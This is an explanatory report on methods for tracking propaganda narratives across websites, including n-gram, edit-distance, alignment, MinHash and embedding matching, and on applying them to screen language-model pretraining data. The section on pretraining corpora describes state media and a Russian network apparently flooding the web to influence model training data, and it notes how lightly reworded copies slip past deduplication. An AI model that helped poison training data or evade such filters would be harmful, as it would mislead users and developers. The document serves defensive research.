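# Tracking narratives across websites and platforms: methods from influence-operation research and their use in screening AI training data

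## What it means to track a narrative

Narrative tracking means following a claim, or a linked set of claims, across the texts that contain it. Researchers developed most of the methods to study state propaganda and covert political campaigns, where the same message appears on news sites, blogs and social media accounts that may or may not be connected. Some researchers have begun to apply these methods to the web text that developers use to train language models.

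The false story that US-funded "biolabs" in Ukraine were a secret weapons programme is a convenient example because many different publishers carried it. Russia had been spreading insinuations about American-funded laboratories in former Soviet states since at least 2011, according to the political scientist Scott Radnitz in Michigan Public's *How the false Russian biolab story came to circulate* (2022). The laboratories are real, but they are part of a public health programme. Ukraine owns and runs them, and the United States has supported their research into pathogens to help prevent outbreaks, as Klepper and Fichera (2022) explained in *Russia's bioweapon conspiracy theory finds support in U.S.*

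Snopes' *Ukraine, US Biolabs, and an Ongoing Russian Disinformation Campaign* (2022) describes a Twitter thread that a follower of the QAnon conspiracy theory posted on 24 February 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion. The thread compared a map of Russian missile strikes with a map of supposed biolabs, and the conspiracy website Infowars soon amplified it. Russia's Ministry of Defence published what it called evidence on 6 March. Fortune's *China is peddling a conspiracy theory about U.S. operating 'dangerous' biolabs* (2022) reports that two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the US military of operating "dangerous" biolabs. The Fox News host Tucker Carlson gave the story segments on 9 and 10 March, and Russian state media regularly replayed clips from his show. On 24 March the Russian ministry added President Biden's son Hunter to the story, and Carlson's programme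 highlighted the new version that evening.

### Four kinds of match

The number of outlets that carried the biolabs story depends on whether a researcher counts texts with the same words, the same template, the same claim or the same topic.

Matching words is the strictest test. It catches copypasta, which is text republished verbatim or with small changes such as an added hashtag. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer, 2020) reports that small groups of accounts repeatedly posted identical text in a campaign against Syria's volunteer rescue service. Long identical passages rarely arise by chance, so they are good evidence of a common source. The test misses passages that a publisher has rewritten.

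A template is a fixed text with slots that each publisher fills in differently. An invented example about biolabs is "Residents of [town] fear the American laboratory near [landmark]", printed on forty local-looking websites. Each site's sentence is different, but the shared wording reveals the template. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, reported near-identical templates across languages in the AI-written texts of influence campaigns (*4th EEAS Report on Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Threats*, 2026).

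A narrative is a claim, or a linked set of claims, about the same events or subject that recurs across texts, even when most of the words change. *Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages* (Waight, Messing and colleagues, 2025), which traces the biolabs claim through news sites, includes excerpts from two articles published on 23 April 2022, one by the Russian state outlet Sputnik and the other by Infowars. Both relay a Russian general's assertion that the US was planning to frame Russia for using weapons of mass destruction, so they share a narrative. The excerpts have little wording in common beyond the general's title and his list of weapons, and Infowars adds details about a power station and a former chemical plant.

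Topic is the loosest level. *Comparative Analysis of Engagement, Themes, and Causality of Ukraine-Related Debunks and Disinformation* (Singh, 2022) sorted false tweets into topics, and one group combined claims about US-backed bioweapon labs with claims of an American plan to infect Russia using migratory birds. The two stories are related, but someone could believe either without the other. Texts on the same topic can also contradict each other, as an accusation and its fact-check do.

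Even when a text matches on the claim, a person has to read it, because a journalist has to state an allegation to rebut it. Waight and colleagues cite earlier work on another Russian claim, about neo-Nazi influence in Ukraine's government. Dozens of stories on right-wing US websites repeated the claim. Mainstream outlets mentioned it even more often, but frequently to debunk it.

### How to measure likeness

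Tracking narratives by computer requires numerical measures, and a few basic ones recur in nearly every study. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The invented sentence "The US funds secret labs in Ukraine" has seven words and therefore three five-word n-grams, starting with "The US funds secret labs". Documents that share many long n-grams probably have a common source.

To turn that overlap into a score, researchers write each text as a vector, a list of numbers that here records how often each n-gram occurs. Cosine similarity then expresses how closely two vectors point the same way. The calculation multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

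cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For n-gram counts, the result runs from 0 (no n-grams in common) to 1 (the same n-grams in the same proportions). Changing "Ukraine" to "Georgia" in the example leaves two of the three n-grams unchanged, so the similarity is 2 / (√3 × √3), or about 0.67. In a text this short, a single synonym can defeat the measure. Changing "secret" to "hidden" instead gives a similarity of 0, because "secret" is the fourth word and appears in all three n-grams.

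Researchers usually address that problem with embeddings. An embedding is also a list of numbers, but a trained language model produces it to represent the text's meaning, so "Washington pays for hidden Ukrainian research sites" should have an embedding close to the example sentence's even though the two share no n-gram. Researchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity too. However, texts about the same thing tend to score high regardless of what they claim about it, and Waight and colleagues warn that measures of this sort produce many false matches.

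An algorithm can use such scores to group similar passages into clusters. The Sputnik and Infowars articles would probably fall into one cluster, and a report on wheat prices into another. A person still has to check whether a cluster corresponds to a narrative.

Precision and recall measure how well any of these tools performs. Precision is the share of flagged items that actually match, and recall is the share of all matching items that the tool flags. Suppose 100 articles in a collection make the biolabs claim, and a tool flags 50 articles, of which 40 make it. Its precision is 80% (40 of 50) and its recall is 40% (40 of 100). Loosening the threshold for a match usually raises recall and lowers precision. An investigator looking for plagiarism may prefer higher precision, while someone who must not miss a case will want higher recall.

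### Why publishers end up with the same material

A match shows that two texts are alike, but not why. Two newspapers may have quoted the same official or bought the same wire story. One may have copied the other, or both may have drawn on a third text that the researcher never collected. The direction of influence is unclear in the biolabs story, since American social media users were spreading it before the Russian ministry's big announcement. Waight and colleagues raise the possibility that demand in the West prompted the Kremlin to mount a larger campaign.

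One of these explanations is coordination, which means that publishers act on a shared plan or source, openly or covertly. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reduce the idea to two or more actors who perform activities to achieve goals. They stress that much of it is legitimate, such as boycotts, protests and the crisis messages of democratic institutions. The better-known phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which Facebook introduced in 2018, covers only groups that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

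An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what an audience believes, often with its source hidden. In *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023) define the term broadly enough to include advertising and a government's polio vaccination drive. They then judge each operation by the transparency of its origins, the quality of its content and the actions it encourages. Their account of the American campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq includes both open and covert activity. President Bush and three senior officials claimed on at least 532 occasions, under their own names, that Iraq had or sought weapons of mass destruction or had ties to al-Qaeda. After the invasion, the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print stories written by American troops.

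The same campaign helps explain why operators repeat themselves. A White House group coordinated the administration's daily message, and speakers who work from a central script make similar statements. China offers a more literal example. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* uses a collection of news articles that the state scripted. Operators also want their message to seem to come from many voices. One US official told reporters that it was "quite another thing when Iraqis do it", meaning that calls for regime change sounded better from Iraqi dissidents than from Americans.

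Reusing a text also takes less labour than writing a new one, and software has made even rewriting easy. EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 41 the year before, and found that operators valued a steady stream of content above careful targeting. Much of the material was poor and attracted little genuine engagement. Even when it persuades no one, automated rewriting makes narratives harder to track because it removes the copied wording that is easiest to find.

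Open coordination is easier to document than covert coordination because the source is visible, as when a state news agency distributes an article or a ministry issues a press release. Covert coordination hides the link, for instance behind a website that poses as independent. The third EEAS report classes official state channels and state-controlled outlets as overt. Its two covert types are state-linked channels, which do not disclose the connection, and state-aligned channels, which investigators cannot tie directly to a state but which behave as if they belonged to its network. Among roughly 3,000 of the most active channels in its 2025 data, EEAS classed 9.5% as overt and 90.5% as covert. State-aligned channels account for 86 of those 90.5 percentage points, so for most of the covert channels the connection to a state is inferred from behavior and not proven.

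The biolabs story has the same grey zone. China's foreign ministry repeated it openly. *Happenstance* (2022), a study of Russian state media narratives on Reddit, found it in five articles on waronfakes.com, a disinformation site styled as a fact-checker. *The Dynamics of Political Narratives During the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) cites a finding that the largest group of coordinated accounts tweeting about biolabs also heavily retweeted Russian and Chinese state-funded media, and takes this as a sign that Russian and Chinese users may have coordinated. That is possible, but people who believed the story would have had their own reasons to share those outlets.

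### Searching for a known text, and discovering an unknown narrative

Researchers track narratives in one of two ways. In the first, they start from a seed text, which is already known to belong to a campaign, and look for matches. Someone could take the Russian ministry's statement of 6 March 2022 and compare every article in an archive with it. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the archive, and for each article the researcher has a definite question to answer: does it repeat the statement? The weakness of this method is that it can only find texts related to the seed. A seed from early March contains nothing about Hunter Biden, so searching with it would miss a separate narrative about him.

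In the second job, the researcher has no seed and wants to know which narratives recur in a collection when nobody has named them yet. Any text could match any other, so n texts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. Waight and colleagues had 3,491 articles on the bioweapons story, which make about 6.09 million pairs. Their full archive of 692,560 articles would make some 240 billion. They avoided comparing that many by first selecting articles with keywords such as "biolab" and "pathogen" alongside "Ukraine", so even they knew their subject in advance.

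Computing power solves only part of the problem, because true matches are so rare. By the same study's estimate, a person would need to read 1,450 random pairs of the bioweapons articles to find one pair that made the same claim about the same event. This rarity makes it very hard to measure recall, the share of existing narratives that a tool finds, because in open discovery nobody has a full list of them. Researchers often use case studies instead, or scores that reward tight clusters, but neither shows what the tool missed.

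Discovery also returns a lot of irrelevant material, because most repetition in the news is ordinary. When a summit takes place, for example, hundreds of outlets report it in similar terms. Analysts also have to decide where one narrative ends and the next begins. Russian officials alleged at different times that the laboratories were developing pathogens to target particular ethnic groups and that Ukraine would attack Russia with infected birds and bats. An analyst could reasonably treat these claims as one narrative or two, and the choice changes every later count.

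### How developers make a pretraining corpus, and why anyone would screen it

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of mostly web text on which developers first train a language model. It begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Many developers use pages already collected by Common Crawl, an open repository that has gathered web data over the last 18 years (Princeton SPIA, 2026). Software then extracts the text, stripping out menus, advertisements and code. Filters remove spam, pages in unwanted languages and pages that score poorly for quality. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, partly to save computing time and partly because models tend to memorise repeated passages. The order and strictness of these steps vary between corpora.

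None of the steps checks whether a hundred pages express a hundred opinions or one. Deduplication will catch a press release that fifty sites have copied word for word, but if each site rewords it, all fifty versions may stay in the corpus, and a model may learn the claim as if it were widely held. That is one reason to screen for coordinated text. There is some reason to think the concern is practical. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media can shape what models produce through their training data, and EEAS suspects a Russian network named Portal Kombat of flooding the web with multilingual articles to influence that data. A developer could look for coordinated claims about AI itself in the same way, but nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from political propaganda, so we can only infer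 how well they would work on that subject.

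## Finding copied text, templates and scripts

Copied wording is the easiest sign of a common source to search for. Researchers can count the runs of words that two texts share, count the edits that would turn one text into the other, or look for a single shared passage in otherwise different documents. Each method tolerates some changes and fails on others, so it helps to know how publishers tend to change a text before reprinting it.

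### Shared runs of words

Cosine similarity is one way to score the n-grams that two texts have in common. The other standard score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of n-grams that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The invented 12-word sentence "The ministry claims American laboratories near Kharkiv bred dangerous viruses in secret" has eight five-word n-grams. If a second website changes "near" to "outside", the five n-grams that include that word change. The other three appear in both versions: "The ministry claims American laboratories", "Kharkiv bred dangerous viruses in" and "bred dangerous viruses in secret". The cosine similarity between the versions is therefore 3/8, or 0.375. The Jaccard index is lower, at 3/13 or about 0.23, because the two versions contain 13 different n-grams in total.

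If the website instead changes the fourth word from "American" to "US" and the ninth from "dangerous" to "deadly", every n-gram contains a changed word, so both scores fall to zero. Anyone who read the two sentences side by side would still see that one came from the other.

Replacing a word changes at most five n-grams, however long the text is, so each edit has less effect on a longer document. A 600-word article has 596 n-grams, and changing one word leaves 591 of them intact, for a cosine similarity of 0.99. To remove every shared n-gram, an editor would have to change at least 120 well-spaced words, compared with two in the example sentence. N-gram matching is therefore much more reliable on articles than on headlines or tweets.

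If an editor replaces a share p of the words at random positions, a five-word n-gram survives with probability (1 − p)⁵, however long the text is. About 59% survive when one word in ten changes, and 24% when one in four does. Real edits are usually less evenly spread. An editor may write a new opening, cut two paragraphs and leave the rest alone, so the untouched paragraphs keep all their n-grams.

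Shorter n-grams are more likely to match after a text has been edited. The example sentence has ten three-word n-grams, and four of them remain intact after the two changes that altered all the five-word ones. But shorter n-grams also produce more accidental matches, since unrelated articles often share a phrase such as "the foreign ministry".

Choosing a cut-off is partly an empirical question. In their study of state media and language models, Waight and colleagues set the cut-off for a match at a cosine similarity of 0.2 and checked that human readers saw signs of copying in most pairs above it. By the formula above, an article's similarity to the original would fall below 0.2 if an editor replaced a little over a quarter of its words at random.

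A low cut-off also helps find copies on cluttered web pages. Suppose a 3,000-word page contains a full 300-word article along with comments and advertisements. If no n-gram repeats, the article accounts for 296 of the page's 2,996 n-grams. The cosine similarity is 0.31, which passes the cut-off, while the Jaccard index is only 0.10. This is a good reason to prefer cosine similarity when looking for reprints on cluttered pages.

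### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers count the edits in characters, words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). To compare pairs of different lengths, they divide the number of edits by the length of the longer text. This normalised edit distance ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 when turning one text into the other takes as many edits as replacing it entirely.

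For the example sentence with two changed words, the edit distance is 2/12, or about 0.17. That is a close match, even though the two versions share no five-word n-gram. Edit distance works well for short messages that someone has altered slightly, which is where n-grams work worst.

How much difference to allow again depends on the purpose. Waight and colleagues asked language models to complete phrases from Chinese state media, and counted a completion as a near copy if its distance from the real ending was below 0.4. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used a stricter threshold to find duplicate documents. They required an edit similarity above 0.8, equivalent to a normalised distance below 0.2.

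This measure works poorly when copied text is reordered or surrounded by other text. Swapping the two halves of the example sentence takes 12 edits, so the distance is 1, the maximum, although four of the eight five-word n-grams remain intact. Turning the 300-word article into the 3,000-word page that contains it takes 2,700 insertions, so the distance is 0.9 although the page includes the whole article.

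Edit similarity is also slow to compute. The usual algorithm fills in a grid with a cell for every pair of positions, so comparing two 1,000-word articles takes a million steps. Lee and colleagues saved time by calculating edit similarity only for pairs that a faster n-gram test had already selected, but this means the second test can't find duplicates that the first one missed. The example sentence with two changed words has an edit similarity of 0.83, high enough to count as a duplicate under their rule if the units are words. But it shares no n-grams with the original, so the first test would not select it.

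### A shared passage inside different documents

If a publisher copies one paragraph from a press release and writes the rest of the article from scratch, any measure that compares whole documents will give the two texts a low similarity score. Local alignment can still detect the copied paragraph because it scores only the stretch where the two texts match best.

The standard technique is the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. Pial and Skiena (2023), in *GNAT*, adapted it to stories. The algorithm sets one text along the top of a grid and the other down the side. The cell H(i, j) holds the score of the best alignment that ends at word i of one text and word j of the other:

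H(i, j) = max { H(i−1, j−1) + S(i, j), H(i−1, j) + g, H(i, j−1) + g, 0 }

S(i, j) is positive if the two words match and negative if they do not, and g is a penalty for skipping a word. The first option in the brackets pairs the two words and extends the alignment. The second and third skip a word in one of the texts. The zero lets the alignment restart, so unrelated opening paragraphs don't lower the score of a shared passage further on. When the grid is full, the software finds the cell with the highest score and traces back from it to find where the shared passage begins.

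If each matching word adds one point and each mismatched or skipped word subtracts one, a publisher that copies a 40-word passage, replaces two words in the middle and adds another produces a score of 38 − 2 − 1 = 35. The score is the same whether the surrounding article has 50 words or 5,000.

Even unrelated texts have a best alignment, since some words will match by chance. To learn what counts as a high score, Pial and Skiena aligned 250,000 pairs of unrelated books. The top scores followed a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest values in random samples, so they could calculate how often a given score would occur by chance. The same approach could work for news, but the comparison texts would have to be news articles on similar subjects, because two reports on the same summit will have more in common than two novels.

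Filling in the grid for every pair in a large archive would take too long. Passim, a free tool that Romanello and Hengchen (2021) explain in a tutorial, narrows the search first. By default it indexes five-word n-grams and considers only documents that share at least five of them. It then aligns the texts, drops very short alignments and groups the related passages into clusters. Researchers have used it to follow articles through historical newspapers, where scanning errors interfere with exact matching. Its clusters may contain reprints of an article, repeated advertisements, or texts such as horoscopes that follow the same journalistic template.

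By default, passim ignores any n-gram that appears in more than 100 documents. This is a reasonable way to exclude stock phrases, but it could cause passim to miss text copied in a large influence operation. If 150 websites print the same script word for word, every n-gram in the script is over the limit. A researcher who expects a large campaign should raise the limit.

For passages that match exactly, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, which is faster. They joined all the documents in a corpus into one long string and listed every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of a passage begin with the same words, so they end up next to each other in the list, where a single pass finds them all. The researchers looked for repeated runs of at least 50 tokens. In C4, a corpus of 360 million web documents, they found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs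 that occurred 61,036 times.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Even the news archive in the biolabs study has too many pairs of texts to compare one by one, and a web corpus is far larger. MinHash can find the pairs with high n-gram overlap without comparing every pair.

The method uses a hash function, which turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. The software applies the function to every n-gram in a document and keeps only the lowest number. Each distinct n-gram across two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the documents have the same minimum only if both contain that n-gram. The chance of this is the number of shared n-grams divided by the total, which is the Jaccard index. Repeating the process with many hash functions gives each document a list of minimums, called a signature. The share of positions where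 two signatures agree estimates the documents' Jaccard index.

Comparing all the signatures with each other would still take too long, so the software divides each one into b bands of r hashes. It compares two documents only if they agree on every hash in at least one band, and it can find such documents by sorting the bands. If the Jaccard index is s, the chance that a whole band agrees is sʳ. The chance that it does not is 1 − sʳ, and the chance that all b bands fail is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The probability that the software compares the pair is therefore:

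P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the probability is about 92% for a pair with s = 0.8 and about 5% for one with s = 0.5. More hashes make the transition sharper. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hashes, in 450 bands of 20. By the same formula, the probability is then 99.5% at 0.8 and 0.04% at 0.5.

This is very efficient for finding near-identical documents, but it discards edited copies after surprisingly few changes. The table below shows the expected results for five-word n-grams and 14 bands of 8 hashes when an editor replaces words at random positions in a long article.

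| Words replaced | Cosine similarity | Jaccard index | Chance of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.24 | 0.13 | below 0.001% |

An article with one word in ten replaced is still an obvious copy, and its cosine similarity to the original is almost three times the 0.2 cut-off. But with these settings, MinHash would miss the pair about 99 times in 100. Deduplication with MinHash can therefore miss lightly edited copies as well as reworded ones.

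An investigator could choose looser settings. With 50 bands of 2 hashes each, the chance of comparing that pair rises above 99%, but about 12% of pairs with a Jaccard index of just 0.05 would also be compared. In a large collection, that could mean billions of useless comparisons. No setting helps when a text has been reworded so thoroughly that it shares no n-grams with the original, because s is then zero and so is the probability of comparing the two.

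### Separating a template from its slots

A template is harder to match than a straight copy because the wording changes at regular intervals. Lee and colleagues give an example from C4 of two flight advertisements that both begin "Affordable and convenient holiday flights take off from your departure country". One offers flights from Canada to Switzerland and the other from the USA to Croatia, with different airports, starting months and numbers of flights per week.

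The advertisements are 45 and 46 words long, ignoring punctuation. They share 19 five-word n-grams, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.46 and a Jaccard index of 0.30. MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes would almost certainly not compare them directly. Edit distance is a better guide here, because nine word edits are enough to turn one into the other, which is a normalised distance of about 0.2.

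Aligning the two texts word by word shows the slots, the places where the words differ. But two variants are not enough to find every slot. Both advertisements say the flights run until October 2019, so the end date looks like part of the frame. A third advertisement, for a winter route, would show that the date is also a slot. With more variants, the researcher can also see what kind of information goes into each slot, such as a country, a date or an airport code.

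Once the researcher has identified the frame, they can replace the contents of the slots with a neutral marker and search again. The invented sentence about residents who fear an American laboratory would then be identical on all forty websites. A researcher who does not yet know the template could replace all place names, dates and numbers before matching, but this would also make many ordinary weather reports and sports results look alike.

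Grouping variants also helps, because two variants that are too different to match directly can still be connected through others in between. Lee and colleagues linked every pair of matching documents and treated each connected group as one cluster. Most of the clusters in C4, about 1.8 million, contained only two documents, but 280 had more than 5,000 and the largest had 250,933. The drawback is that a few accidental links can join unrelated groups.

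Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and in Wikipedia seemed to be computer-generated, and was identical apart from names, products, dates and similar details. For example, two Wikipedia pages about categories of the same television award had the same standard explanation of how to read the list of winners. So a large cluster of templated pages is usually evidence of shared software or a house style. To suspect an influence operation, an investigator would need to look at the claims in the shared text and at why the publishers would want to hide that they share it.

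These methods all work only within a single language. To align the AI-written templates that EEAS found in several languages, someone must first translate them.

### Phrases that serve as signatures

A short phrase can sometimes identify material from a particular source. A good signature is common in that source and rare everywhere else. Frequency alone is not much use, because the most common phrases in a government's press releases may also be the most common in all official writing.

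Waight and colleagues used lasso regression to choose their signatures, the 1,000 sequences of 20 words most strongly associated with state-coordinated material. That material consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. They compared this material with a random sample of Chinese web documents that had a cosine similarity below 0.1 to any of those articles. Lasso weights each phrase by how well it separates the two groups and sets most of the weights to zero, leaving only the most useful phrases.

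Twenty words is close to the median sentence length in their sample of scripted news, which was 22. A phrase that long is unlikely to recur by accident and takes little computation to search for. It can also survive when an editor cuts most of an article or when a web page mixes several texts. The researchers used the phrases to test what commercial language models had memorised.

A signature phrase may be common to a whole political culture rather than specific to one script. Chinese news media and government documents use standardised wording for sensitive subjects. Waight and colleagues think the spread of this wording across the Chinese internet probably accounts for more of their matches in web data than direct reprinting of scripts does. An official who repeats a familiar formula may not be following a specific order. Signature phrases are therefore best for finding candidates. Local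 alignment can then show whether two documents share more than the formula.

### Government scripts in Chinese newspapers

In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used copied text to measure scripted propaganda on a national scale. They define scripted propaganda as the coerced reprinting of lightly adapted articles that the government wrote. The orders typically come from the Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees ideology and the media, and the text typically comes from a state outlet such as the news agency Xinhua.

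Newspapers also print agency stories by choice. A mandatory Xinhua article and a voluntary one can look exactly the same, so textual similarity cannot separate them. The researchers instead looked for many newspapers publishing the same article at the same time, as a central order should produce.

The researchers' main dataset contains over 11 million articles from 46 local Party and commercial newspapers, published between 2012 and 2022. According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of the research from a Stanford centre on China's economy, they grouped similar articles by day and looked for groups that appeared in 10 or more newspapers. This threshold is demanding because more than a fifth of the newspapers have to carry the article on the same date.

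They checked in two ways that this rule identified scripts. First, they looked at material that newspapers share for ordinary reasons. Weather reports and football stories rarely formed groups of 10 or more, which suggests that routine syndication seldom reaches that scale. Second, they took more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives from the website China Digital Times and linked them to the articles that newspapers went on to publish.

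The directives are unusually good evidence, because most studies of coordination have no record of the orders. A leaked directive can confirm that a particular article was compulsory, but the absence of one doesn't show whether a group of matching articles was voluntary. The rule based on the weather and football baseline is probably least certain on the biggest political days, because many editors might choose to run the official account of a major Party meeting without an instruction. The rule also misses any script that went to fewer than 10 of the newspapers, or that some of them held over until the next day.

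By this measure, scripted articles rose from 6.1% of the content of Party newspapers in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. On front pages, the share rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. On nine days out of ten, more than 80% of Party newspapers carried at least one scripted article. Commercial newspapers printed them too, although SCCEI gives two ranges for the increase, 2% to 4% and 4% to 6%. On peak days, scripted articles made up as much as 30% of the articles in major newspapers according to the paper's abstract, but more than 50% in Party newspapers and more than 30% in commercial ones according to SCCEI.

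Newspapers also made fewer changes to the scripts as the decade went on. This finding is about political control, but it also affects the measurement. If editors changed scripts more heavily in 2012, a method that relies on similar wording may have missed more of them in the early years. Some of the apparent growth could then come from scripts becoming easier to detect. That seems unlikely to explain a threefold rise on front pages, but it could explain part of the smaller overall increase.

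Scripted articles covered a broader range of subjects than one might expect of propaganda. About 41% of articles on diplomacy were scripted, as were 22% of those on nationalism and values and nearly 10% of those on crises and on crime. One scripted story from May 2012 was a factual-sounding report on heavy rain and disaster relief. A search for ideological language would probably have missed it, but the matching rule works whatever an article's subject.

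The researchers also examined 1.07 million articles from 708 newspapers in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early January 2020 the newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, nearly all scripted. The daily total reached 1,250 on 21 January, two days before the Wuhan lockdown, and later settled at between 10,000 and 15,000. A count of outlets in those first weeks would have shown many newspapers in agreement, although they were mostly repeating a single source.

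### Shared text without a hidden hand

Outside that setting, researchers rarely have leaked orders or a fixed list of newspapers, and they have to consider more ordinary reasons for a match. News sites often reprint each other's articles. Lee and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 13.6% of RealNews, a collection of 31 million articles from news sites, compared with 3% of C4. They attribute many of the near-duplicates to the same news article appearing on several sites.

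GEC (2024), a report on Xinjiang coverage by the US State Department's Global Engagement Center, used text similarity to identify Chinese state media articles that other outlets had reprinted. Some repeated Chinese officials' claims that American statements about Xinjiang were lies, while others only gave the number of COVID-19 cases in the region. The centre also checked which state outlets nine of the publishers linked to. China News Service was the most common, and the centre thought subscriptions to the agency's newswire were the likely reason. Text similarity correctly identified where the articles came from, but a match alone doesn't show whether an article denies abuses or reports case numbers, or whether its publisher has a secret arrangement or a commercial subscription.

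Scripts don't always come from governments. In 2018 Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American company that owns local television stations, had anchors at many of them read the same message about false news. Transcripts of those broadcasts would match on every measure described here, and the match would correctly indicate central direction. But the company was domestic, and its ownership of the stations was public. Viewers of a single station could not easily tell that anchors in other cities were reading the same words.

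## Comparing texts by meaning when the words differ

If each of Sinclair's anchors had put the company's message in their own words, a search for shared wording would have found little. To match a paraphrase with its original, researchers need to compare what the texts mean. D3lta, a tool from the French government agency VIGINUM, compares short social media posts by their embeddings, edit distance and language. The biolabs study uses a slower method for news articles, in which a language model lists each article's claims and then compares the lists.

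### How D3lta sorts pairs of posts

*Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023) presents D3lta, a tool built for VIGINUM, which monitors foreign information manipulation for the French state. D3lta is designed to show both whether two posts match and how an operator altered the message. It labels each pair of posts as copypasta, rewording, translation or no match.

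Semantic distance compares the posts' meanings. A freely available model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each post into an embedding of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on 16 languages, so a sentence and its translation should get similar embeddings. D3lta then converts the cosine similarity of embeddings a and b into an angle and divides it by the largest possible angle:

Δ_semantic = (1/π) × arccos[cos(a, b)]

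A distance of 0 means that the embeddings point the same way, and 0.5 means that they are at right angles.

Edit distance compares the letters. D3lta first removes emojis, punctuation and spaces and puts everything in lower case, so posts that differ only in those respects become identical. It then calculates the normalised edit distance in letters. (The paper's printed formula subtracts this figure from 1, but its threshold only makes sense without the subtraction.)

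The language measure is 0 if the two posts are in the same language and 1 if they are not. For tweets, the researchers used Twitter's language labels.

The software applies three rules in order:

1. If the edit distance is below 0.31, the pair is copypasta.
2. If it is not, but the semantic distance is below a chosen threshold, the pair is a rewording when the languages are the same and a translation when they differ.
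3. Any other pair is not a match.

Changing "American" to "US" and "dangerous" to "deadly" in the invented sentence about laboratories near Kharkiv takes 15 letter edits. The longer version has 76 letters, so the edit distance is about 0.20 and the pair counts as copypasta. "The US funds secret labs in Ukraine" and "Washington pays for hidden Ukrainian research sites" share no words, so their edit distance is much larger. D3lta would label them a rewording only if their embeddings were close enough.

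### A test with easy negatives

The researchers built a test set from 300 short texts: English tweets about disasters, French book reviews and *Huffington Post* headlines. They asked ChatGPT to turn each text into copypasta, for example by adding hashtags and inserting up to one word, and separately to "rephrase" it. The translation service DeepL translated the texts into ten languages. This gave 3,000 pairs of each type. As controls, they added 3,000 random pairs of texts from the same three sources, for a total of 12,000 pairs.

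At a semantic threshold of 0.33, the embeddings separated matching pairs from controls with 99.2% precision and 99.2% recall. An embedding model from OpenAI reached 95.2% on both, mainly because it placed translations further from their originals. When D3lta assigned one of the four labels, it was correct for more than 98% of translations and controls and more than 93% of copypasta and rewordings. Copypasta and rewording overlap, and some of the errors were pairs that could reasonably have had either label.

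The scores are excellent, but random pairs are easy to reject because two book reviews picked at random are unlikely to say the same thing. The difficult cases for an investigator are posts that make different claims about the same event, and random selection would produce very few of those. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same 12,000 pairs they used to score it, which tends to inflate the scores.

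The sample data in the documentation for VIGINUM's released software, *D3lta*, includes a harder case, the French sentences "Les chats sont gris" (cats are grey) and "Les chats ne sont pas gris" (cats are not grey). The negation accounts for five of the second sentence's 21 letters, so the edit distance is 0.24 and the software labels the pair copypasta. It also labels the English "Cats are grey" and the negated French sentence as a translation. The same could happen with an accusation and its rebuttal, which can differ just as slightly.

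### From 12,000 pairs to 222 million

Richard and colleagues then tried the tool on a real campaign. In December 2021, Twitter announced that it had removed 277 accounts for amplifying the Venezuelan government's narratives. The researchers took the accounts' posts from January to June 2021 and dropped retweets and anything shorter than 30 letters, which left 21,071 posts from 239 accounts.

For these posts, they lowered the semantic threshold from 0.33 to 0.2, which raises the required cosine similarity from about 0.51 to 0.81. They wanted to reduce false positives, although this also lowered recall somewhat. They added that the stricter setting kept their network graphs light and that they still found all the groups of accounts identified in earlier research.

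Even a low error rate can produce many false positives when a tool compares every pair of posts in a large collection. A collection of 21,071 posts contains about 222 million pairs (D3lta checked somewhat fewer, because it did not compare posts from the same account). If one unrelated pair in 10,000 passed the threshold, the tool would return about 22,000 false matches. The synthetic test could not have ruled out that error rate, because a set of 3,000 controls would probably still contain no errors.

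With the stricter threshold, D3lta flagged 18,315 pairs, of which 9,381 were copypasta, 7,887 were translations and 1,047 were rewordings. Even if all of them were wrong, the false-match rate would be about 1 in 12,000. The pairs involved 2,159 posts, about a tenth of the total, from 177 of the 239 accounts.

Sorting the pairs by type, rather than only counting matches, showed that two groups of accounts reused text in different ways. One group of 17 accounts posted about Alex Saab, a businessman with links to the Venezuelan government, and used copypasta and translation to spread the same messages in Spanish, English and Portuguese. A looser group of 152 accounts preferred copypasta and rewording, and promoted Mexican politicians, alcoholic drinks and the television series *The Walking Dead*. The researchers suggest that different teams, or the same team with different software, may have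 run the two groups.

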